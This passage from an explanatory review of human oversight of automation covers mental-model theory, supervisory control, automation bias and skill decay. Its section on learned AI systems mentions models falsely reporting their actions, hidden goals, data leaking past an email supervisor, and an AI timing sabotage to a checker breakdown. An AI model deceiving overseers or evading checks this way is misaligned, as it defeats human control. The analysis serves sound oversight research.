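where C is the set of commands available in a state and O is the set of observations that can occur there. The user then always knows exactly which commands will work, and the machine never produces an observation that the user did not think possible. The definition is stricter about commands because a wrong belief about a command can lead the user to press a button and wait for a response that never comes. Expecting a warning light that can't actually come on does much less harm.

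Combéfis and Pecheur's algorithm finds the smallest such model by grouping states that the user does not need to tell apart. It first groups all the states that offer the same commands. If the same action leads some states in a group to one group and some to another, the algorithm splits that group, and it repeats this until no group needs splitting. States can share a group even if an observation can occur in only some of them, because the user does not control observations.

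The transmission's driver can only push the lever up from low, only pull it down from high, and do either from medium. The algorithm therefore starts with the same three groups as the mental model that failed. Pushing up from the third low gear leads to high, while pushing up from the other two leads to medium, so the algorithm puts the third gear in its own group. An automatic upshift from first gear now stays within the low group, but one from second gear leaves it, so the algorithm separates those two gears and stops at five groups.

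Combéfis and Pecheur also modelled an air conditioner from its user manual, with five possible values for temperature and humidity. The system model had 154 states and 885 transitions, and the smallest adequate mental model had 27 states and 150 transitions. The user can ignore the fan speed, the swing of the air vents and whether the machine is currently cooling. The user has to know the temperature setting, but only because the "up" and "down" buttons stop being available at the ends of the range. If the designer instead treats a press at the limit as a command that does nothing, the user no longer needs to know the temperature setting either.

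Full control does not require the owner of an air conditioner to know what temperature they have set, though most owners would like to know. Combéfis gives a starker example from the Boeing 777. The flight director has one switch for the captain and one for the first officer, which gives four combinations of on and off. Both switches always work, so the smallest mental model that allows full control has a single state. By this definition, a pilot can have full control of the flight director without knowing whether it is on.

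Combéfis and Pecheur deal with this by also requiring that the mental model always give the machine's current mode correctly. If each combination of on and off counts as a mode, a pilot has to distinguish all four. But somebody has to decide beforehand which differences count as modes, and the algorithm takes that decision as given. How meaningful the small numbers are therefore depends on how well the designer chose what the user should care about.

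### The method on a Boeing 777 autopilot

*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) applies the method to a NASA model of part of a Boeing 777 autopilot. The model consisted of 38 tables of rules and was too large to analyse whole. The method lists every state of the machine, and the number of states multiplies with each new variable, so a couple of dozen variables with wide ranges produce too many. The researchers had to analyse fragments and narrow the ranges, for example by allowing only five target speeds.

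One fragment, covering parts of the speed and heading controls, had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions. Of these transitions, 8,697 were internal and so invisible to the pilot, but none of them affected which commands the pilot could give. The smallest mental model for full control had 25 states and 180 transitions.

Combéfis also tested how the display changed the number of states in the mental model. Showing the target speed reduced it from 25 to 21. Showing the selected direction of flight increased it to 146, but a pilot could presumably ignore the extra reading, so the increase may come from the method rather than the task. When the display showed every variable except the modes, the mental model needed only one state. A pilot would then have nothing to remember from one moment to the next but might still be unable to learn the model, because its 10,270 transitions amount to a list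 of what each command does for each combination of readings.

The analysis also found a possible error state, which researchers usually call mode confusion. After the pilot pressed the speed knob, the autopilot could be holding the current speed or could already have switched by itself to maintaining a target speed, with no visible sign of which it was doing. Formal models of this kind are also useful after accidents. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, applies them to two fatal crashes.

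All these results assume an ideal pilot. Combéfis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model an operator who gets distracted and misses an observation. In the transmission example, a driver who misses a single gear change in low may be wrong about the lever from then on. Full control of the fragment therefore requires at least the 25 states, and a real pilot may need to know more to recover from a mistake.

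### When no mental model is good enough

Some machines have no smallest adequate mental model. Combéfis shows that one exists exactly when the machine has full-control determinism, which means that after any sequence of commands and observations, the same commands are available in every state the machine might be in.

The condition is necessary because, if it fails, some visible history fits two states that offer different commands. A mental model based only on the visible history gives the user one list of commands, which can't match both states. If the condition holds, the user can always form an adequate mental model by keeping track of the set of states that fit the history so far. All the states in the set offer the same commands, and the user expects any observation that could occur in at least one of them.

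Combéfis found a failure in a 1,088-state model of a video recorder. If the user presses "play" when the tape is almost at its end, the recorder may start playing, or it may play for an instant and then start to rewind by itself. The pause button works during playing but not during rewinding, and the user gets no signal when the recorder switches. Adding a signal would repair the failure.

Hidden differences are common, and most are harmless. A machine can enter either of two internal states at random and full control is still possible, as long as the difference affects only what the user will see later and not which commands work. The hidden difference in the altitude example is harmful because the same command leads to different modes depending on where the capture started.

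These proofs hold however intelligent the user is and however much they remember. Even an overseer with superhuman reasoning could not tell whether the aircraft would descend if they had the same cockpit display and a history that fit both cases. But a person of ordinary ability can run a machine without knowing about thousands of its states if the differences between those states don't matter for the task. This is strong evidence against the claim that an overseer needs a complete model, at least for machines that someone else has analysed completely.

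### Supervisors that can only forbid

Many overseers only want to stop a machine from breaking a rule and do not need to use all of its features. Murray Wonham, who also worked on the internal model principle, and Peter Ramadge developed a theory of this in the 1980s, called supervisory control theory. In it, a machine produces a series of events, such as a request, a breakdown or the end of a job. A supervisor watches these events, though it may not see all of them, and can disable some of them. In the basic theory, it cannot make an event happen.

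A rule is a set of permitted sequences of events. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) states the central theorem that a supervisor that allows exactly the permitted sequences exists if and only if the rule is controllable and observable.

- **Controllability** means that no event outside the supervisor's power can break the rule. If the machine has followed a permitted sequence and can then produce an event that the supervisor can't disable, the longer sequence must be permitted too.
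- **Observability** means that the supervisor sees enough to apply the rule. If two permitted sequences look the same to the supervisor, the rule can't permit an event after one of them and forbid it after the other, when the machine could produce that event in both cases.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, uses the example of two users who share one resource, such as two programs, A and B, that share a printer and must never print at the same time. A supervisor that can block the start of printing stops B from starting while A is printing, and stops A from starting while B is printing. If the supervisor could block only requests, the rule would not be controllable, because nothing could stop both programs from printing once both had made a request. The supervisor would need a stricter rule that allowed only one request at a time.

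Now suppose the supervisor can block printing but can't see when A finishes. It can't tell a history in which A is still printing from one in which A has finished, yet the rule forbids B to start in the first and permits it in the second, so the rule is not observable. The supervisor can still prevent a clash by never letting B print after A has started, but B may then wait forever even though the printer is free.

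When the rule is enforceable, this supervisor only has to track whether the printer is free and which program is using it. It can ignore what the programs calculate and why they print. The supervisor's designer must also know which sequences of events the programs can produce and which events the supervisor can detect and block. This is still much less than a description of how the programs work.

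A supervisor that disables everything it can will often satisfy the rule, but it is useless, so engineers look for the one that forbids as little as possible. If the supervisor sees every event, a single least restrictive solution exists, and the time needed to compute it grows only moderately with the number of states. But the number of states grows very quickly as machines are added. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) gives the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have about 10 million states. If the supervisor sees only some events, there may be no single least restrictive solution, and even when engineers find an enforceable rule, building a supervisor for it can take an impractical amount of computation.

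### Applying the proofs to learned AI systems

Calculations of the smallest mental model an operator needs assume that someone knows the machine completely, that it has a manageable number of states, that it does not change, and that observations of it are accurate. These assumptions are all doubtful or false for a large neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

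Size is a problem more in practice than in principle. A language model that reads 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs. That number is finite, but a method that could not handle 38 tables of autopilot rules could not list them all. Ramadge and Wonham allow the machine to have infinitely many states, and they note that most of their qualitative results do not depend on any particular representation of it. The theorems may therefore hold for a system even when nobody can compute the answer.

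A more serious gap is that the developers of a neural network have all its numbers but not the table the merging algorithm needs, which shows which situations lead to which behaviour. The randomness in many AI systems' outputs is a smaller difficulty. *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Deng, Yang and Qiu, 2018) extends controllability and observability to machines whose events have probabilities, and proves that the new conditions are still necessary and sufficient for a supervisor to exist. However, the theory starts from a model that includes those probabilities, and nobody has them for everything a language model might do.

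AI systems also change. Retraining replaces the machine, and an AI agent given a new tool can produce new kinds of events. A mental model that was adequate before an update is not guaranteed to be adequate afterwards.

The proofs assume that an observed event has occurred, but a language model can give a false account of its own actions. In the theory, the statement "I have deleted the file" and the deletion are separate events, so an overseer who treats the statement as an observation of the deletion starts the analysis with a mistake. Records kept by separate software are closer to the observations the theorems require.

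Full control means little for a chatbot, because the user can type any text at any time and any text may come back. A mental model with a single state, in which the user may type anything and expects anything, therefore satisfies the definition. As with the flight director, but on a much larger scale, the user knows which inputs work and very little else.

An analyst could try to fix this by naming the modes that matter, such as whether a system is pursuing its user's goal or a different one. But if the system behaves identically in both modes until some later moment, the user cannot tell from its behavior until then which mode it is in, whatever mental model they use. As in the altitude example, the remedy would be to make the hidden variable visible, which is one hope behind research that looks inside neural networks.

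Another approach is to replace the network with a rough model that lumps many states together. Combéfis illustrates a problem with this using a counter whose exact value is replaced with "negative", "zero" or "positive". Adding one to "negative" can give either "negative" or "zero", so the rough model is ambiguous even though the real counter is not. As a result, the merging algorithm may report that no adequate mental model exists when one does.

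Supervisory control works much better with rough models. Suppose an overseer lists only the actions an AI agent can take, such as opening a file or sending an email, and assumes the agent might attempt them in any order. If a rule is controllable and observable under that assumption, the supervisor can also enforce it on the real agent, which can't produce any sequence the assumption leaves out. The overseer doesn't need to know anything about the agent's network. The guarantee still holds after retraining, as long as the list of actions stays complete and the supervisor can still see and block the same ones.

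Suppose a company forbids an agent to send email outside the company after it has opened a confidential file. If the supervisor sees every file the agent opens and can block any email, it only has to remember whether the agent has opened such a file. This works however capable the agent is, as long as everything the agent sends out of the company goes through the supervisor.

If nobody records which files the agent opens, the rule is no longer observable. The company could deny the agent access to either confidential files or outside email. Either measure prevents the leak, but each blocks something the other allows, and allowing both confidential files and outside email would bring the danger back. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) identifies the general cause, which is that two observable rules can combine into one that is not observable.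 Relative observability is one attempt to deal with this. An overseer with poor records therefore has to give up some useful behaviour, and the theory does not determine which.

The proof's weakness is that it covers only the listed actions. An agent might put confidential text into a web search, which sends the data out of the company even though the proof is still correct about emails. A supervisor that only forbids actions also relies on inaction being safe, which is usually true for an agent that answers letters but never for an aircraft in flight.

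Many of the rules that people most want to enforce depend on what an action means rather than what type of action it is. An overseer can block every email, but enforcing a rule against misleading customers requires someone to judge what each email means. If the agent knows much more about the subject than the overseer, the overseer may see the whole email and still be unable to tell whether it breaks the rule.

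## Experiments on attention and skill in people who watch automation

A person could have an adequate mental model of a machine and still fail to oversee it, because real people, unlike the ideal operator in proofs about mental models, miss signals and forget things. Psychologists have studied what happens to attention and skill when automation does most of the work. Many of their experiments test part of Lisanne Bainbridge's argument about automation.

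### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch that the automation is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't.

Taking over requires physical skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been watching may handle the plant like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the plant is hardest to run.

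Taking over also requires knowledge, and people find it harder to recall what they rarely use. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. Some people worried at the time that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

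Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

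Bainbridge's most serious objection is that no one can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because companies install computers to make decisions faster than people can and to take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what the operator should use to judge them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that if a person must check the details, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if these are less efficient.

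Bainbridge supported the argument with other people's studies and ran no experiment to test it. Later experiments support much of it but suggest a different reason why people monitor badly.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with variable automation.

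When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can watch a display for more than half an hour. It suggests that people with several tasks withdraw attention from whichever seems to need it least. An overseer with no other duties might therefore do much better than one who is also steering. However, failures were frequent in these sessions, so the experiment can't show how well anyone would watch for a fault that occurs once in ten years.

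The result also complicates Armstrong's suggestion that people will watch a system closely if it often fails. Some participants used automation whose reliability was constantly low, so changes in reliability may do more than low reliability to keep people checking.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong prompt for another six.

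Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it did not prompt them about, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong prompts about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges or the map contradicted the prompts. Only one student followed none of the six wrong prompts, and 23 percent followed all of them.

The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The students also underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. They knew to trust the other instruments but still often failed to act on what those instruments showed. A good mental model is therefore not enough for oversight, although the experiment does not show how much of one is necessary.

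The aid was still useful overall. Students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses over all 100 events, and the others averaged 83.7. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the averages were about 83 and 72. Whether the aid was worth having depends on how much worse it is to miss a rare event than to get a routine one wrong. In an aircraft, missing one could be far worse.

Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine, but later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

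Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events and follow wrong prompts. Training about these errors reduced how often people followed wrong prompts but not how often they missed events, possibly because people have no cue to check the gauges when an event comes without a prompt. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, their term for both kinds of error. That is probably too strong if it means that training has no effect, since training did make people less likely to follow wrong prompts.

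Planted defects, which factories and airport security already use, give inspectors more to find. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Planted defects carry some of the same risk if an automated checker examines the items first. A defect has to get past the checker to test the inspector, who may then conclude that the checker is bad. Managers can reduce this risk by revealing afterwards which defects they planted.

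### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies expert knowledge to a problem, did some of the work. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that automation had turned people from active participants into passive observers. Unlike skill decay, this can happen within a single session.

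Much of the later research on levels of automation has tried to reduce this problem, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). In 2014, Linda Onnasch and co-authors combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine at a low degree might only collect or interpret information, while one at a higher degree also chooses an action or carries one out. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and people's performance.

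More automation generally helped routine performance while it worked, with an average correlation of +0.51. It tended to go with worse performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand, with an average correlation of −0.34. Of the nine experiments behind the breakdown figure, five showed harm from more automation, three showed practically no relation and one showed a benefit. More automation also tended to go with lower situation awareness (−0.29).

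The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and co-authors therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever their ability to take over matters. The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The correlations also reflect how consistently experiments found a significant difference, not how large the difference was.

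It is also uncertain how well these results apply outside the laboratory. In most of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same experiments, doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies of partly automated cars found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but that findings on workload disagreed.

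Bainbridge's remedy for slow takeovers depends on how fast a failure develops. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is practical. If the failure takes only a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the plant. For failures in between, operators can gain time with a few responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

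### Skill after long use of automation

Laboratory sessions are too short to show how skill decays over months or years. Most evidence on that comes from professionals, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) brings much of it together. In a 2014 simulator study, Stephen Casner and co-authors found that pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position. A 1998 review of research on many kinds of task, by Winfred Arthur and co-authors, likewise found that unused skills decay faster when they involve thinking or accuracy than when they are mainly physical.

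This is a problem for oversight, because noticing that an autopilot is flying the wrong route takes thought, not hand control. It also means a pilot could land smoothly in a test and still have lost much of the skill a supervisor needs.

Manual control does depend on practice, however. In a study published in 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school. So a long career does not make up for a lack of recent practice, as Bainbridge had argued about plant operators. The study doesn't prove that practice caused the difference, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much the pilots flew. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often.

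Colonoscopy is a closer parallel to checking for errors. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors reported on several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas. In procedures done without the AI, the adenoma detection rate (the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma) fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards.

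The drop is serious if it reflects lost skill, but the study was observational and compared two periods. Gan and Gan point out that the patients may have differed between the periods, or that the doctors may have made less effort without AI to help. A doctor used to prompts might look less carefully for a while without having lost any ability. A trial could separate these explanations by introducing the tool at different centres in random order and regularly testing doctors without it.

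People who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. In a 2026 experiment on people learning a new programming library (a collection of ready-made code), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found that AI help can affect how much people learn, depending on how they use it. The experiment studied learning, so it doesn't show how fast an experienced programmer's skill would decay. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them, and that some users may never become expert enough to intervene. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use.

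The simplest remedy is for operators to keep doing some of the work by hand. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where this would be absurd. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves from a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to focus on general problem-solving strategies. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on the operators' intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

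Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. Under US rules, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

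The reactor rules are better suited to the problem because they include tests and practice with abnormal events. Requiring a number of landings or hours ensures only that people have done the job recently. A pilot can meet the landing requirement while leaving nearly all the navigation to the computer, although navigation involves the kind of thinking that seems to fade fastest. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand during normal flights and in training, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills.

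All this costs money, and the benefit appears only when something fails. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker human backup

The owners of very reliable automation may also have the least reason to pay for that training. Gan and Gan show this with a mathematical model of an organisation that uses skilled staff and an automated checker to find a certain kind of error in its work. The checker sometimes breaks down, and the organisation loses 15 percent of its existing skill each period. Each period, it chooses how much to spend on practice and training to minimise the total of that spending and the expected harm from missed errors. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill, so the result does not depend on complacency.

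The model measures how well someone can tell errors from sound work with a standard index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of sound work flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline, what people can detect without special training, is 0.25. The organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, so it detects a share of errors equal to Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion.

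A weak checker adds 2.25 to d′². With that checker and no specialised skill, the organisation would detect only about 47 percent of errors, so skill is worth maintaining. The organisation keeps skill at 5.12, which raises d′² to 7.62 and detection to 86.8 percent. When the checker fails, d′² falls to 5.37 and the staff still detect 75.0 percent of errors.

A strong checker contributes 16 and would detect about 99 percent of errors even if the staff had no specialised skill. Extra skill can catch hardly anything more, so the organisation stops routine practice and lets skill fall to 0.48. It detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works. When the checker fails, d′² is only 0.73 and the staff detect 21.5 percent. They recover much of the lost ground as the organisation starts training again:

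| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the frequency of breakdowns for illustration. With their values, the checker is out of action a fifth of the time in the long run. They do prove the general direction of the effect for a simpler, two-period version of the model, as long as better checking reduces the value of extra human skill. That condition can fail if it takes an expert to interpret the checker's reports, because a better checker could then make expertise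 more valuable.

Using the strong checker is a reasonable choice, because over a long run of working and broken periods, the organisation that has it misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0 percent. It does worse only during breakdowns, when it misses 41.3 percent and the other misses 23.0 percent. The averages assume that errors are equally common at all times, which may be wrong. For example, the same software update could disable the checker and introduce new errors. An attacker, including an AI system trying to get sabotage past human auditors, could also wait for the first moment of a breakdown, when the organisation with the strong checker can miss 78.5 percent of errors.

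One remedy is to require a minimum level of detection during any breakdown. In the model, a minimum of 50 percent raises costs by about 15 percent with the strong checker and not at all with the weak or intermediate one. A promise to retrain people after the checker fails is no substitute. If skill shrinks by 10 percent per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needs in order to stay at the required level until then. It could also accept more false alarms during the breakdown. If it flags and holds up 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, detection with the least skilled staff rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

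An organisation can enforce such a minimum only if it knows how well its staff detect errors without help. Gan and Gan propose testing staff on planted errors with the automated checker switched off. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases can distinguish staff who would catch half the errors from staff who would catch 90 percent, but it is too small to detect the skill lost in one period. Running the checker on new cases of the same kind would show whether it has got worse, which partly answers Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails. The tests cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

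## Experiments on whether knowing how a machine works helps people oversee it

The students in Skitka's study often followed an aid that they knew could be wrong, but knowing how a machine works might still help people oversee it. The direct test is to explain the machine to some people, give others only instructions, and compare how the two groups do.

### A control panel with and without an explanation

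Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether knowing how a device works helps people learn to operate it. The 40 participants used a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights, and their goal was to make one of the lights flash. Half of them first studied a diagram and a few pages of text that presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, and the knob and buttons determined which accumulator fed the weapon. The text didn't explain how a booster or an accumulator works. The other half got no explanation. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal use and eight for malfunctions.

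The people who had seen the diagram learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, and the others took 270. Over three later tests, those who had seen the diagram chose a correct procedure 80 percent of the time, and the others 67 percent. In the last test, a week after the training, the gap was smaller, with 78 percent against 71.

Kieras and Bovair also made some procedures wasteful on purpose. For example, learners had to go through the whole firing sequence even when an unlit lamp had already shown that the booster was dead. A week later, the people who had seen the diagram took a shortcut in 48 percent of the cases that allowed one, compared with 16 percent for the others.

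People took 19 minutes on average to learn the explanation, and it saved them less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures. It would hardly have been worth learning for someone who would only ever carry out those procedures.

It also encouraged one kind of mistake. People who had seen the diagram were more likely to decide that the weapon could not fire and give up without pressing the button. This accounted for 28 percent of their errors, compared with 5 percent of the other group's. People who think they know how a machine works may therefore skip a test that would show they are wrong.

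In a second experiment, ten new participants had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five with the diagram needed 7.4 actions on average to make the light flash for the first time, against a minimum of seven. Four of the five without it happened to find the other accumulator first, a route that takes five actions, but they needed 26. When parts of the machine began to fail, people without the diagram tried about 23 actions per malfunction in the first round, compared with nine for those who had it. By the third round they needed only about eight, having learned by trial and error to run the panel just as efficiently, though on a machine where mistakes had no consequences.

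The recordings suggest that the diagram had another benefit. All five people without it complained that the device was unreliable or random, and three suspected the experimenters of tricking them. Only two of the five with the diagram called the device unreliable, and none suspected a trick. This benefit seems more relevant to oversight than the time saved, because someone who can't see any pattern in a machine's normal behaviour will have trouble recognising a fault.

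### Which part of the explanation helped

The diagram and text contained several kinds of information, and the story might simply have made the task more interesting. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) tested these possibilities separately with 30 students in four groups. One group learned how the controls, lights and components were connected, along with the *Star Trek* story. A second learned only the connections, with uninformative component names such as "pulser". A third read about the imaginary physics of the weapon, including its matter-antimatter power source and energy storage rings, but nothing about the controls. The fourth got no explanation. All the students then had to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations, some with broken parts.

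| Average number of actions tried | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Not told how the controls connect | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Told how the controls connect | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections cut the number of actions by more than two-thirds. The physics lesson may have helped slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant, with only five people in each of the groups that didn't learn the connections. People who knew the connections gained nothing from also knowing what the parts were for.

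So the useful knowledge was about internal workings, but only about which control affects which path and which light shows the state of which part. Kieras and Bovair concluded that such knowledge can be "very superficial and incomplete" and that it helps only if it lets the user infer what to do. Nearly everyone can use a telephone without knowing how the exchange works, because the procedures are few and obvious. Knowledge of the mechanism becomes valuable when the user faces a fault, a new goal or a half-forgotten procedure, which is also when an overseer has to step in.

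This agrees with the proofs that an operator can ignore any difference between states that doesn't affect the task. It is less clear how far the result extends to larger machines. The panel was so simple that a one-page diagram was nearly a complete model of the system, and Kieras and Bovair warned that a very complex machine might need an explanation too complex to be worth learning. Their participants also operated the device and never had to watch it run by itself.

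### What airline pilots know about their automation

An airliner's flight management system is a much larger machine that follows a stored route, pursues target speeds and altitudes, and changes modes by itself. In a 1994 study, Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested what 20 pilots knew about the system by having them fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 training simulator. They designed the hour-long flight around events that would expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

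Few pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a landing, but more had trouble with unusual situations. Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. At that speed, the system pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out disconnecting the system. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

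Later in the flight, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the signal's indication had disappeared.

Fourteen of the pilots had flown this kind of cockpit for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were just finishing their training for it. The experienced pilots did much better on only three tasks. Sarter and Woods thought pilots don't often correct their mistaken beliefs because the situations that would expose them rarely come up, and the displays give little feedback when they do. Some pilots could recite a rule about the system but failed to use it in flight.

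The study can support either side of the argument over whether people need to understand a system to oversee it. Pilots flew the routine parts of the trip well despite large gaps in their mental models, so they evidently didn't need complete ones for that. But the gaps could have been dangerous in an emergency. Sarter and Woods also didn't teach any of the pilots more about the system, so the study doesn't show that teaching would have helped.

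Pilots' explanations of surprises show where the gaps lie. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, described five incidents to 202 airline pilots and asked what could have caused them. One was the altitude trap that Degani and Heymann analysed. In 178 usable questionnaires, the share of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations varied widely:

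| Incident | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude | 49% |
| Aircraft ignores a turn command just after takeoff | 48% |
| Aircraft fails to join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Aircraft misses altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

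Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted who would do well. The type of incident mattered much more. A pilot flying by hand could overshoot the radio beam for the same reasons as the autopilot, so most pilots could work out what had happened. The altitude trap has no equivalent in manual flying, and the last two incidents depend on calculations that the flight computer doesn't display. Pilots therefore seem to understand automation best when it does the job roughly as they would, which is discouraging for anyone overseeing a machine that works in an unfamiliar way.

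Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, which data it uses, which target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. They don't think pilots need the engineering details. This knowledge resembles what helped in Kieras's experiment, though the survey didn't test whether such training works. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* makes the same recommendation but warns that this knowledge is only a framework and isn't sufficient by itself.

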